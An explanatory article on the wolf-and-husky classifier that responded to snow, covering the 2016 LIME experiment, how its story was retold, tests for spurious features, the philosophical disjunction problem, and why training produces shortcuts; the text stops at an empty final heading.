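# Reading a neural network's internal variables, and the wolf classifier that detected snow

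## The wolf and husky classifier that detected snow

A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as a photo, to one of several classes, such as "wolf" or "husky". In machine learning, a computer derives the rule for that assignment from examples, and the rule can be very different from the one its builders intended. Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what a trained model responds to, often by interpreting the numbers the model computes before it produces its output.

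The field's stock example is a classifier for wolves and huskies that responded to the snow behind the animals. It comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), a University of Washington paper that introduced a method for explaining single predictions. The three researchers deliberately built a bad classifier and then checked whether students would notice, although people usually tell the story as an accident that the method uncovered.

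### Training sets, weights and held-out accuracy

A classifier learns from a training set, a collection of inputs that are each labeled with the correct class. *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022) gives the example of 10,000 photos, half tagged "cat" and half tagged "dog". During training, a program goes through the photos repeatedly and adjusts numbers inside the classifier, mostly weights, so that the classifier makes fewer mistakes. After training, the numbers stay fixed, and the classifier can sort photos that were not in the training set.

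Logistic regression is about the simplest classifier of this kind. It multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, and then p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The x's are the inputs, the w's the weights and b the constant. The classifier outputs one class if p is above one half, which happens exactly when z is above zero, and the other class otherwise. Singh's talk slides, *Explaining Black-Box Machine Learning Predictions*, use a loan decision with two inputs, savings and income, and the rule 10x₁ + x₂ − 5 > 0. An applicant with x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 2 gets z = 1, which logistic regression would turn into a probability of about 0.73. With only two weights, anyone can see that higher values of either input favour a yes and that a unit of x₁ counts ten times as much as a unit of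 x₂.

A classifier's builders usually test it on examples they kept out of training, and the fraction it labels correctly is its held-out accuracy. In the cat and dog case, a classifier that mislabels 20 of 500 cats and 25 of 500 dogs has an accuracy of 95.5%. But the held-out photos normally come from the same collection as the training photos. Any quirk in how someone gathered the photos is therefore present in both sets, and a classifier that exploits the quirk scores well on both.

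Ribeiro and colleagues reported a real case of this with text. They trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, using an old and widely used collection of posts from internet discussion groups. It was right on 94.0% of held-out posts, but on only 57.3% of web pages they had gathered separately, 819 for each subject, where chance would give 50%. Part of the problem was in the message headers. The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. When people removed many such giveaways from the training data by hand, the resulting classifier did worse on held-out posts (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%). Anyone choosing between the two by held-out accuracy would therefore have picked the one that did worse on the web pages.

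A feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of a word or of snow. A shortcut, which many papers call a "spurious feature", is a feature that is correlated with a class in the training data but doesn't make an input a member of that class. The word "Posting" is an example. The intended concept is what the builders want the classifier to respond to, in this case the subject of the text.

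### Twenty photos and one layer of a network

The wolf classifier was a logistic regression too, but its inputs came from a neural network that Google had already trained for another purpose.

A neural network is made of layers, and each position in a layer is a unit. A unit computes a weighted sum of numbers from the layer before, typically sets the result to zero if it is negative, and passes it on. The number a unit holds for a given photo is its activation. The network in question was Inception. In *Going deeper with convolutions*, Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) describe the version they entered in that year's ImageNet challenge, a competition in sorting photos into 1,000 classes. It has 22 layers with weights, and the last of them produces a score for every class. The classes include Siberian husky and Eskimo dog, and the list *imagenet classes* also has timber wolf, white wolf and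 red wolf, so the full network already had some ability to tell these animals apart.

Ribeiro and colleagues used almost none of the Inception network, because they took the activations of its first max-pooling layer, which sits close to the input. If they used the version of Inception they cite, the network first slides 64 filters of 7 by 7 pixels over a photo of 224 by 224 pixels. Each filter produces one number at each of 112 by 112 positions, depending on how well the patch there matches the filter's weights. Max-pooling then keeps only the largest number in each 3 by 3 neighbourhood, moving two positions at a time, which leaves a 56 by 56 grid for each filter. That makes 200,704 activations per photo, more than the 150,528 colour values in the photo itself.

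Most of these early filters respond to simple features. In *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, Olah, Cammarata, Schubert and colleagues (2020) examined the units of the first five layers and found that the first consists mostly of detectors for edges at a particular angle and for contrasts between colours. Units that respond to fur, or crudely to heads, appear only several layers later, and the wolf regression never received their activations. It did receive information about position, because every filter had a separate activation, and so a separate weight, for each place in the frame. Such weights make it easy to detect a pale, smooth lower edge of the frame but hard to detect a wolf's muzzle, which is in a different place in every photo. The wolf paper gives no reason for choosing this layer, but the choice suited the aim of producing a bad classifier.

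The researchers intentionally trained a bad classifier. They hand-picked 20 training photos so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. They then ran the classifier on 60 more photos. They report that it output "wolf" if there was snow "or light background at the bottom", and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

The published evidence that the classifier responded to snow is thin. Apart from that description, the paper reports one husky in snow that was classified as "wolf" and one wolf without snow that was classified as "husky", and it prints the husky photo next to the explanation that the paper's method produced for it. It gives no accuracy figure for the 60 photos and no count of how many showed a husky in snow or a wolf without it. A fair number of such photos would be needed to establish that the classifier relied on snow. The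 description also mentions a light background, which, taken literally, means that a husky on pale sand would be classified as a wolf. "Pale-ground detector" would therefore be a somewhat more accurate name than "snow detector", the one that stuck.

Van Busschbach (2023) made a small reproduction of the classifier in *Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME*, a bachelor's thesis at Utrecht. He did not have the original photos, so he took new ones from Google Images and again trained on ten wolves in snow and ten huskies without snow. He gave the regression raw pixel colours instead of using Inception. On ten test photos with the same arrangement of snow, it got seven right, which isn't much, since random guessing would get seven or more right about one time in six. It did label a husky in snow as a wolf, and it labelled a wolf with only a little white below it as a husky.

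The more interesting result was unplanned. When he applied the explanation method to a wolf photo, it marked both the snow and the wolf's brown leg. He went back to his photos and saw that most of the wolves had some brown fur at about that spot in the frame. He had chosen the twenty photos for one regularity and had apparently introduced this second one without noticing. His evidence for the leg is thin (one photo, and an explanation method that he found to be unstable), but the result is hardly surprising with so few photos and tens of thousands of weights.

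### The test with 27 students

Ribeiro and colleagues built the bad classifier to test people. They recruited 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning, because the task required some familiarity with spurious correlations. Each student first saw ten photos with the classifier's labels. Eight labels were correct, but the classifier had labelled a wolf without snow "husky" and a husky in snow "wolf". The students then said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the two animals apart.

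The participants then saw the same ten photos again with explanations from LIME, the paper's method, which marks the patches of a photo that push the output towards a class. They answered the same questions again. Three independent evaluators read the answers to decide who had named snow or the background as something the classifier might be using.

Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 participants trusted the classifier, and afterwards 3 did. The number who named snow or the background rose from 12 to 25. The paper says this demonstrates that explanations are useful for getting insight into a classifier, but acknowledges that the sample is small.

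The study is probably large enough to support the finding about snow. The paper gives only totals, not how many students changed their minds in each direction, but the totals imply that at least 13 students began to name snow and at most 2 stopped. If the second viewing had no real effect, and each student who switched was equally likely to switch either way, a split as lopsided as the one observed would occur less than once in 400 tries, even with the least favourable breakdown consistent with the totals. The evidence for a fall in trust is weaker. If seven students lost their trust and none gained any, chance would produce such a split about once in 64 tries. But the totals would be the same if ten lost trust and three gained it, and chance would produce a split like that about once in 11 tries.

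Ruling out luck does not show that the explanations made the difference. No control group saw the ten photos a second time without explanations, so the effect of the marked patches can't be separated from the effect of another look and more time to think. The students were also asked the same three questions again, which people usually take as a hint that their first answers were wrong.

The questions invited suspicion from the start. Ask people who have sat through lectures on spurious correlations whether they would trust an algorithm "in the real world", and a fair number will start hunting for the catch. Seventeen of them distrusted the classifier before they had seen a single explanation. Only 12 had named snow by then, so at least five were suspicious for some other reason, or for none that the evaluators counted. (The reverse happened as well. With 25 students naming snow and 3 still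 trusting the classifier, at least one student must have done both.)

The 12 participants who identified the snow without explanations could work this out from the ten photos, because the presence of snow matches the classifier's output in all ten and the actual animal matches it in only eight. Held-out photos gathered in the same way as the training photos would have contained no husky in snow and no wolf without it, so a builder checking them would not have had the two mistakes as a clue. This makes the "before" figure hard to interpret. It probably overstates how many people would spot the snow in an ordinary check of held-out photos, so the test may understate how much the explanations help. On the other hand, the participants were trained, had every reason to look for a flaw, and were given a very crude one, so their results may not carry over to a user who suspects nothing.

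The experiment also lacked a decent classifier for comparison, so the fall in trust can't show whether explanations make people distrust bad classifiers or just make them more distrustful. A separate experiment in the same paper, using the Christianity and atheism texts, does better because people had to choose between the original classifier and the cleaned-up one. According to Singh, 89% picked the better one. But the participants knew that one of the two might be worse, and they saw highlighted words, which are easier to name than patches of a photo.

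### How the story changed in the telling

Most people hear about the wolf classifier second-hand, usually in an altered form. Some of the changes began with Singh's own slides, which show a row of wolf and husky photos under the line "Only 1 mistake!" and only later reveal, "We've built a snow detector…". In the published test, the classifier made two mistakes on ten photos, not one. The slides also omit that the researchers had set out to build a snow detector. Singh may well have said so aloud, and the late reveal teaches the point well because the audience trusts the classifier first.

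Whatever Singh said, the accidental version is the one that was written down. The University of California, Irvine, where he was by then an assistant professor, reported on one of his talks. According to the report, a student had made a wolf and dog classifier in a few hours, and it "seemed to work—at first" but turned out to recognise snow. The report does not mention anyone planting the snow.

Later accounts depart further from the original experiment. *The Pitfalls of Benchmarking in Algorithm Selection* (2025), a research paper, says explanation techniques revealed that most of the wolf photos in a "Husky vs. Wolf" dataset had snow. In the original experiment, the authors deliberately chose wolf photos that all had snow before they trained the classifier. Aveni's *Chihuahua or Muffin?*, a company blog post, says the classifier was highly accurate at first, dates the paper to 2017, and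 puts the snow behind the huskies.

The other common mistake is to say that a deep neural network learned to detect snow. Inception's weights stayed fixed, and the 20 photos were used only to train a logistic regression on some of its earliest activations. *"Why Should I Trust You?"* contributes to the confusion by saying that the students speculated about what "the neural network" was picking up on, and Singh's slides have the heading "Neural Network Explanations". Even careful readers repeat the mistake. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay on a similar story, quotes a 2017 article in which a neural network learns to tell dogs from wolves by grass and snow. The essay points out that the classifier was bad on purpose, but still calls it a neural network. Van Busschbach, who was copying the experiment from the paper, writes that the inputs came from Inception's first "soft-max" layer,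 but the paper says max-pooling. A soft-max layer comes at the end of the network and contains the scores for timber wolf and Siberian husky, so a regression on those would have been a far better wolf classifier.

The tank story that the essay investigates is older. In it, an army trains a neural network to find tanks in photos, and it works perfectly, but then somebody notices that all the tank photos were taken on cloudy days. In other versions, the photos were taken on sunny days or in the morning, or came from a roll of film that turned out darker. The essay collects versions going back decades, finds no original, and concludes that the incident probably never happened. The wolf classifier did exist, but the popular version of its story has taken on the same plot, in which the builders are pleased with their classifier until they learn that it detects snow.

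Because Ribeiro and colleagues put the snow in the training data deliberately, the example is not evidence that ordinary data collection produces snow detectors, or that an explanation method can find a shortcut nobody was looking for. The classifier of religious texts is better evidence of shortcuts that arise by accident. It was trained on a standard collection that no one had rigged, and Ribeiro and colleagues remark that many researchers had unwittingly published classifiers for that collection that would not work well on other data.

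Planting a shortcut on purpose is a legitimate method that researchers still use, with more control than 20 hand-picked photos allow. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) introduces Pawrious, a set of computer-generated dog pictures. In its training data, 90% of the companion dogs are on snow and 10% are in jungle, and the proportions are reversed for working dogs. The held-out pictures include all four combinations of dog and background, so errors on companion dogs in jungle and working dogs on snow reveal a classifier that relies on the background.

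## What it takes to show that a classifier responds to snow

The builder of a wolf classifier wants a function f, the intended concept, that assigns "wolf" to every photo of a wolf and "husky" to every photo of a husky, whatever is behind the animal. Training produces another function g, the learned rule, which also assigns a class to any photo. By the usual standard, training has gone well if g(x) = f(x) for every training photo x, but this standard doesn't limit what g does with other photos.

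The 2016 experiment used 20 training photos and 60 further ones. There are 2⁶⁰ ways, about a billion billion, to sort the 60 photos into two classes, and all of them are compatible with a perfect score on the 20. Held-out photos can distinguish a pure snow detector from a classifier that always identifies wolves correctly only if the two disagree on some of those photos. If they disagree on 1% of them, the snow detector still has a held-out accuracy of 99%.

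### Wolves on grass and huskies in snow

Two animals and two backgrounds make four kinds of photo. The table gives the output of four simple rules for each kind.

| Photo | "Wolf" if it shows a wolf | "Wolf" if it shows snow | "Wolf" if it shows both | "Wolf" if it shows either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow | wolf | wolf | wolf | wolf |
| Husky on grass | husky | husky | husky | husky |
| Wolf on grass | wolf | husky | husky | wolf |
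| Husky in snow | husky | wolf | husky | wolf |

All four rules agree on wolves in snow and huskies on grass, so even thousands of such photos can't show which rule a classifier follows. The intended concept and the snow rule give different labels only for wolves on grass and huskies in snow. A tester needs both kinds, because a classifier that labels huskies in snow as wolves might follow either the snow rule or the "either" rule, and only wolves on grass can separate those two. Real classifiers add up weighted evidence and seldom match any rule exactly, so the tester also needs enough photos of each kind to report the share labeled as wolves.

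*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) reports something close to the "either" rule in real classifiers trained on ImageNet. About 15% of the training photos for "hummingbird" show a bird feeder, and another 15% show part of one. Such feeders appear in no other class. Four classifiers labelled photos of feeders without hummingbirds as "hummingbird", including two photos with bees on the feeder, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. Most of the training photos had no feeder, so the classifiers presumably learned to detect the bird as well.

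Ordinary held-out photos would not reveal that a feeder alone can produce the label "hummingbird", because the photos with feeders also have hummingbirds in them. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore searched a separate collection of 9 million photos and added some from Flickr. They chose the feeder photos partly because all four classifiers got them wrong. The photos therefore show that a feeder can be enough to produce the label, but not how often it is.

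### The share of photos that switch

A tester can add snow to existing husky photos instead of looking for photos of huskies in snow. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a number called the spurious score. They needed classifiers that definitely relied on a shortcut, so they planted one, for instance by pasting a hospital's tag onto the hand X-rays of all the children in one age group. They then had to check that the trained classifier had learned to rely on it.

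To compute the score, take inputs that do not contain the planted signal and that the classifier does not already assign to the class linked with that signal. Add the signal to each of them. The score is the share that the classifier now assigns to the linked class:

score = P[ g(x + c) = j, given that x lacks c and g(x) ≠ j ]

Here c is the signal, j is the class that goes with it in the training data, and x + c is the input x with the signal added. The condition g(x) ≠ j excludes inputs already classified as j, since adding the signal can't switch them to j.

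If a tester pastes snow into the backgrounds of 50 snowless husky photos that the classifier labels "husky", and 46 switch to "wolf", the score is 46/50 = 0.92. Adebayo and colleagues count a classifier as relying on a signal if its score is above 0.85, so this one counts as relying on snow. With only 50 photos, though, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.81 to 0.97, so the true score could be slightly below the threshold. They call a classifier normal if it scores below 0.1 for every class and for all three signals they tried (the tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background), so a classifier that scores 0.5 fits neither category.

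A high score means that adding snow is usually enough to produce the output "wolf". The classifier may still respond to the animal, because the "either" rule in the table would also score 1. A low score can also mislead. On husky photos alone, the rule that requires both a wolf and snow scores 0, yet it mislabels every wolf on grass. The definition reduces this risk because it selects test photos by the classifier's output, not by the actual animal. The test photos therefore also include any wolf on grass that the classifier labels "husky", and under this rule adding snow would change that label to "wolf".

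Pasting snow into a photo can leave a visible seam, and it also covers whatever was on the ground and brightens the whole photo. A sensible control is to paste gravel into the same 50 photos in the same way. If the classifier's label changes for only 3 of them, the editing probably didn't cause the effect. If it changes for 40, most of the effect comes from something other than snow, perhaps the seam or the missing grass.

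Neuhaus and colleagues avoided edited photos because masking an object leaves its outline visible, and covering it with a box hides much of the picture. But in unedited photos, huskies in snow may differ from other huskies in more than the snow. For example, more of them may be wearing a sled harness. Tests on edited and unedited photos fail in different ways, so a result that holds in both is much more convincing than a result from only one.

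Neuhaus and colleagues also use the name "spurious score", but for a different measure, the chance that a classifier gives a class a higher probability on a random test photo of that class than on a random photo showing only the shortcut. A classifier immune to the shortcut scores 1, and one that can't distinguish the two kinds of photo scores 0.5. They averaged the score over 100 classes. The network VOLO-D5 labelled 87.1% of ImageNet's test photos correctly and scored 0.882. ViT-B, which had first trained on a larger collection, labelled 86.0% correctly but scored better, at 0.917.

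### Snow, a bright lower edge or no grass

Even a perfect score on such tests leaves the name of the learned feature open. "Snow" is a hypothesis. If every wolf in the training photos stands on snow and every husky on grass, then the wolf photos also have a bright lower edge and no grass, and a classifier that responds to either property gets every training photo right. A tester has to find photos on which the rival hypotheses predict different outputs. With a husky in every photo, so that the correct answer is always "husky", the predictions are:

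| Photo of a husky | If g responds to snow | If g responds to a bright lower edge | If g responds to the absence of grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| On pale sand | husky | wolf | wolf |
| On snow at night | wolf | husky | wolf |
| On dark grass, with snow only at the top | wolf | husky | husky |
| On dark asphalt | husky | husky | wolf |

Images of pale sand and of snow at night are enough to distinguish these three. The bright lower edge best fits the published description of the 2016 classifier.

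There are always more rival hypotheses, such as that the classifier responds to "snow or sand" or to "snow, but only in daylight". Each test photo can rule out only the hypotheses that predict the wrong output for it, and a tester will try only photos that separate hypotheses somebody has thought of. In practice, "it responds to snow" is a claim about how the classifier will label the photos it is likely to be given, and a tester can support that claim without ruling out every other description.

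The hummingbird feature is hard to name with certainty. Neuhaus and colleagues identified it as a bird feeder, based on the training photos that activated it most and an image they generated to activate it strongly. But many of the photos their search returned showed red flowers, with no feeder or hummingbird. They explain that these feeders have parts that imitate flowers, and that the collection they searched contains few feeders. Both explanations are plausible, but they are also consistent with a classifier that responded only to red, flower-like shapes and never to feeders as such. In their later results, they label the feature "bird feeder/red flowers".

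### The disjunction problem

Philosophers ran into the same difficulty when they asked what makes a thought about dogs a thought about *dogs*. On a simple causal theory, a brain state means "dog" because dogs cause it. A fox in poor light can cause the same state, and most people would call that a mistake. But if the state means whatever causes it, then it means "dog or fox", and there was no mistake. This is called the disjunction problem, because a statement joined by "or" is a disjunction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, its best-known form comes from Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin style*. Similarly, when the classifier labels a husky in snow "wolf", the output is an error if it means "wolf", but correct if it means "wolf or snow".

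Much of the debate about what internal states represent is about frogs. A frog shoots out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving, which is usually a fly in a pond but may be a pellet in a laboratory. Whether snapping at the pellet is a mistake depends on whether the frog's brain state means "fly", "food" or "small, dark, moving thing". Fodor imagined a pond where all flies, and only flies, are small, dark and moving. Snapping at flies is then as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things, so the frog's evolutionary history doesn't determine which of the two its visual system is for. The 20 photos used to train the wolf classifier were similarly chosen so that snow appeared in all the photos of wolves and in no others.

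Fred Dretske used the example of an ocean bacterium with tiny magnets inside it. The magnets line up with the earth's field and guide the bacterium down to the low-oxygen sediment it needs. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacterium swims up and dies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, this is an error if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but the magnets worked perfectly if their function is to indicate the local direction of magnetic north.

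One proposed solution, from Dennis Stampe, is that a state means whatever causes it under normal conditions, such as good light, a reasonable distance and nothing in the way. An engineer can test a classifier against this standard once somebody has listed the conditions. Fodor objected that the state might then mean "dog in good light", and that it need not keep the same meaning in fog. For the wolf classifier, the result depends on which conditions are listed. If "normal" means "like the training photos", wolves and snow always appear together, and the test can't show which one the classifier responds to.

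Other philosophers say that what a state means depends on its function, which is what evolution selected it for. Ruth Millikan looks at how the rest of the animal uses the state. The frog eats only if its tongue lands on food, so the state means "frog food". Karen Neander looks at what the visual system is sensitive to. A frog's eye can't detect whether something is nutritious, so evolution can't have selected the state for detecting that, and the state means "small, dark, moving thing". For the classifier, Millikan's approach would probably give "wolf", provided that the users need to know about wolves, and Neander's would give something like "bright lower edge". The first is close to the concept the classifier was meant to learn, and the second is close to the rule it learned. An engineer can investigate what a network is sensitive to by changing its inputs, but has to ask the users what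 they need.

Dretske's own answer was learning. A teacher trains a pupil until an internal state reliably occurs when the pupil sees a dog, and any fox that triggers the state after training is a mistake. Fodor replied that a fox shown just before the end of training would have triggered it too, so the pupil might equally well have learned "dog or fox". These theories can't appeal to what the teacher meant, because that would explain one meaning by another. Fodor also objected that learning has no clear end. That objection doesn't apply to a classifier whose weights stay fixed after training, but the one about the fox does. If the snow detector had been shown a husky in snow one step before training stopped, it would almost certainly have output "wolf" too. Unlike Dretske, the classifier's builder doesn't have to explain where meaning comes from, so she can simply state what she wanted it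 to detect.

Fodor's own solution, asymmetric dependence, is the easiest to turn into an experiment on the network. Foxes trigger the dog state, he argued, only because dogs do. Break the link from dogs to the state and the link from foxes goes too, but not the other way round. With a classifier, an engineer can try to break the links one at a time:

- Remove the response to snow by ablation, which means replacing the activations that carry it by zero or by their averages, and check whether wolves in snow still come out as "wolf".
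- Remove the animal from the photos and check whether snow alone still produces "wolf".

Suppose that removing the classifier's response to snow stops it from labelling wolves "wolf", but snow still produces the label without wolves. The response to wolves then depends on the response to snow, and on Fodor's criterion this supports "snow" as the meaning of the output. It is hard to find the activations that carry the response to snow. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa also objected to the criterion itself, pointing out that an electrode could trigger the brain state that means "dog" without any help from dogs, which breaks Fodor's condition for nearly every brain state. An engineer can likewise set an activation by hand, but she can exclude such cases by restricting her claim to photos.

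Philosophers have not agreed on a solution, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and some accept that the frog's state has no single correct meaning. The meaning of the output "wolf" may also be indeterminate, but the classifier still gives a definite output for a husky on pale sand, and a tester can observe it.

### Who decides that snow is a shortcut

These tests examine what the classifier responds to, so they can't establish that it shouldn't respond to snow. Adebayo and colleagues define a spurious signal as one that encodes the right answer in the data but has "no meaningful connection" to the process that generates the data. A hospital's tag, for example, has no clinical bearing on the age of a patient's hand. They say that judging what is meaningful ultimately takes expertise in the subject.

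The training data can't establish whether snow is a shortcut or the intended concept, because the same photos are consistent with both. Suppose a ski resort wants to sort its photos by whether there is snow on the ground, and somebody gives it the 20 wolf and husky photos, with only the labels changed, to "snow" and "no snow". Snow is now the intended concept, and a classifier that responds to the animal has learned the shortcut.

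A rule based only on snow would misclassify some photos in a larger collection that included all four combinations of animal and background. But a person has to label the husky in snow "husky" based on the intended concept, because the photo doesn't supply the label. The collection would also leave other features untested. If all the huskies wear collars and none of the wolves do, a collar detector classifies every photo correctly, and recognizing the problem requires knowing that a collar doesn't make an animal a dog.

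Whether it is a mistake to rely on a clue can also depend on what the network is used for. Adebayo and colleagues mention a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. If a hospital sends its most urgent cases to a particular scanner, the scanner is a useful clue for estimating how many fractures that hospital will see this week, but it doesn't help a doctor tell whether the bone in the picture is broken.

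Neuhaus and colleagues admit that a proper definition is difficult, and they left the decision to people. A machine learning researcher spent about 45 seconds on each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and marked 337 features as spurious. After a second person checked them, 322 remained. They call a feature harmful only if it can produce the label without the object. This allows a classifier to use some context, as people do. By that standard, a classifier may use snow to settle an uncertain case, such as a blurry photo of a wolf, but it may not label a husky a wolf because of the snow.

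## How training puts the weight on snow

A logistic regression with two inputs can become a snow detector, and it's small enough to work through by hand. Suppose two numbers describe each photo. The animal cue x₁ is +1 for a wolf and −1 for a husky. The snow cue x₂ is +2 with snow and −2 without, twice as large because the background fills more of the frame than the animal. The label y is +1 for "wolf" and −1 for "husky". As in the 2016 experiment, every wolf in the training set stands in snow and no husky does, so x₁ = y and x₂ = 2y in every training photo.

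The classifier outputs "wolf" if z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above zero. (With equal numbers of wolves and huskies the constant b would stay at zero, so it can be left out.) Training also needs a measure of error, the loss. The usual choice here is cross-entropy, log(1 + e^(−yz)), which is close to zero when z is large and has the same sign as the label. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly nudging each weight:

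change in w₁ = η · q · y · x₁ = η · q

change in w₂ = η · q · y · x₂ = 2 · η · q

Here η is the step size and q is the probability that the classifier currently gives to the wrong class. At every step w₂ moves twice as far as w₁. Both start at zero, so w₂ stays twice w₁ throughout training, and we can write the weights as w₁ = c and w₂ = 2c.

An input contributes its weight times its value to the output. For a wolf in snow, the animal contributes c × 1 = c and the snow 2c × 2 = 4c. The factor of two counts twice, once in the size of the cue and once in the weight that training gave it. For a husky in snow, z = −c + 4c = 3c, which is above zero, so the classifier outputs "wolf". For a wolf on grass, z = c − 4c = −3c, and the output is "husky". With a step size of 1, training goes like this:

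| Steps | w₁ (animal) | w₂ (snow) | Probability of "wolf" for a wolf in snow | Probability of "wolf" for a husky in snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 1.15 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 1.64 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

The snow cue can also be spread across several inputs. Four inputs that each track snow, and are each as strong as the animal cue, would together contribute the same 4c as one large input. That is probably closer to what happened in the 2016 classifier, where pale ground along the bottom of the frame would have affected many of the 200,704 activations in much the same way from photo to photo.

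### Other weights that fit the same photos

With c = 1, the weights are (1, 2) and yz is 5 for every training photo. The weights (5, 0), which use only the animal, also give 5 every time. So do (0, 2.5), which use only the snow, and (25, −10), which count snow as evidence *against* a wolf. All four have the same loss on the training photos. This is usually called underspecification, which D'Amour, Heller and colleagues examine in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020).

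These weights all fit the data equally well, so in this example the algorithm and its starting point determine which ones training finds. Gradient descent from zero arrives at the smallest weights that produce a given output, as measured by the sum of their squares. Those weights use both cues, with more weight on the stronger one. The sum of squares is 5 for (1, 2), compared with 6.25 for (0, 2.5) and 25 for (5, 0).

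The classifier that training produces also depends on the starting weights. If w₁ starts at 3 and w₂ at 0, the loss is already low, so training on the same photos hardly changes the weights, and the classifier labels a husky in snow correctly for more than 500 steps. The starting weights matter in practice because most image classifiers today start from a network already trained on a large collection of images, which can tell many animals apart.

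### Gradient starvation

The updates in the table shrink quickly. The first step moved w₁, the animal weight, by 0.5 and the second by only 0.076, because by then the classifier was already giving each training photo a high probability of the correct class, based mostly on the snow. That left little error to change w₁ further. Without the snow cue, w₁ would have reached 2.26 after ten steps instead of 0.82.

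*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, for the case where a frequent feature slows the learning of a rarer one. Under the more general definition in *Gradient Starvation* (2020), one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens with two classes and two features of unequal strength whose learning is coupled, in a network so wide that its output is nearly linear in its weights. These assumptions are strong, but the paper also includes experiments with ordinary networks.

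Its simplest demonstration trains a network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points on a plane. When no straight line separates the classes, the network learns a curved boundary that depends on both coordinates. But if the points are shifted slightly, opening a narrow gap between the classes along the horizontal axis, the network learns to separate them by the horizontal coordinate and makes almost no use of the vertical one. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard remedies against overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

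Replacing the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs did bring the weaker feature back. The new penalty keeps the response to the strong feature from growing, which lets the network learn the weaker one too. It would not help the wolf regression, because the two cues there always appear together. A penalty on the output would still move their weights in the ratio 1 to 2.

### When a few huskies stand in snow

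Most real training sets contain some exceptions. Suppose 5% of the photos break the pattern, half of them huskies in snow and half wolves on grass. A rule based on snow then gets 95% of the training photos right and a rule based on the animal gets all of them right, so training eventually settles on the animal. But with weights starting at zero and a step size of 1, the regression keeps labelling huskies in snow as wolves for about 20 steps. A builder who stopped after 15 steps would have a classifier that was right on 95% of the photos and wrong on every exception.

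Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, start from almost the same data, with cows and camels on grass and sand. They point out that logistic regression, if trained forever, approaches the boundary that lies as far as possible from all four kinds of example, and that this boundary ignores the background. By that reasoning, classifiers shouldn't rely on backgrounds when the animal is always a perfect clue. Two earlier explanations of why classifiers rely on backgrounds don't cover this case. One is that the animal is sometimes hard to see (a blurry wolf, say), so the background adds real information. The other is that the shortcut is simpler.

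They trace the remaining failures to two kinds of imbalance that a shortcut creates in the data, one geometric and one statistical. They study both classifiers stopped after a finite time and those that endless training would reach. The 20-step delay above is a small example of a failure that endless training would remove. They also prove that, in tasks this easy, linear classifiers do not rely on the shortcut if neither imbalance is present.

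In one experiment, a linear classifier had to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Each image came with one extra number, like a background colour, that agreed with the class in some share of the training images and disagreed in every test image. As the share in training rose from 50% to 100%, test accuracy fell steadily. So a classifier can rely on a shortcut to different degrees, and a few exceptions in the training set weaken that reliance without necessarily removing it.

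### Simple features and complex ones

The regression relies more on snow because snow is the stronger of two equally easy cues. A neural network can also rely on a shortcut because it is simpler. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes with that feature alone. If all wolves have high values and all huskies low ones, one piece is enough. If the values alternate in five bands (wolf, husky, wolf, husky, wolf), the boundary needs four pieces.

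They then built images with a simple feature in one half and a complex one in the other. One class had a handwritten 0 above a photo of a car, and the other had a handwritten 1 above a photo of a truck. Either half was enough to classify nearly every image correctly. The network GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone. But on the combined images, GoogLeNet and three other networks scored 100% by using only the digit. Swapping the vehicles at random had essentially no effect on the networks' outputs, while swapping the digits at random reduced their accuracy to chance.

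In a second experiment, Shah and colleagues made the simple feature right only 95% of the time and each complex feature always right. Small networks still relied on the simple feature and reached about 95% accuracy on held-out data, although the same networks reached 100% when the researchers removed that feature. This result is harder to explain away than the first because relying on the simple feature also lowered held-out accuracy, whereas the networks in the first experiment could not have scored any better.

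Shah and colleagues also prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer. The weights on a one-cut feature grow far larger than those on a feature needing two cuts, which barely move from their random starting values. Shah and colleagues hypothesize, but don't show, that shortcuts in ordinary photos are simple in this sense. Nobody can count the straight pieces in a boundary for "wolf", though it is easy to believe that "pale at the bottom" needs fewer than the shape of a wolf. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) similarly note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier work had to use partly artificial images because there was no general definition of a feature. Their own definition covers networks with one hidden layer.

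### Retraining only the last layer

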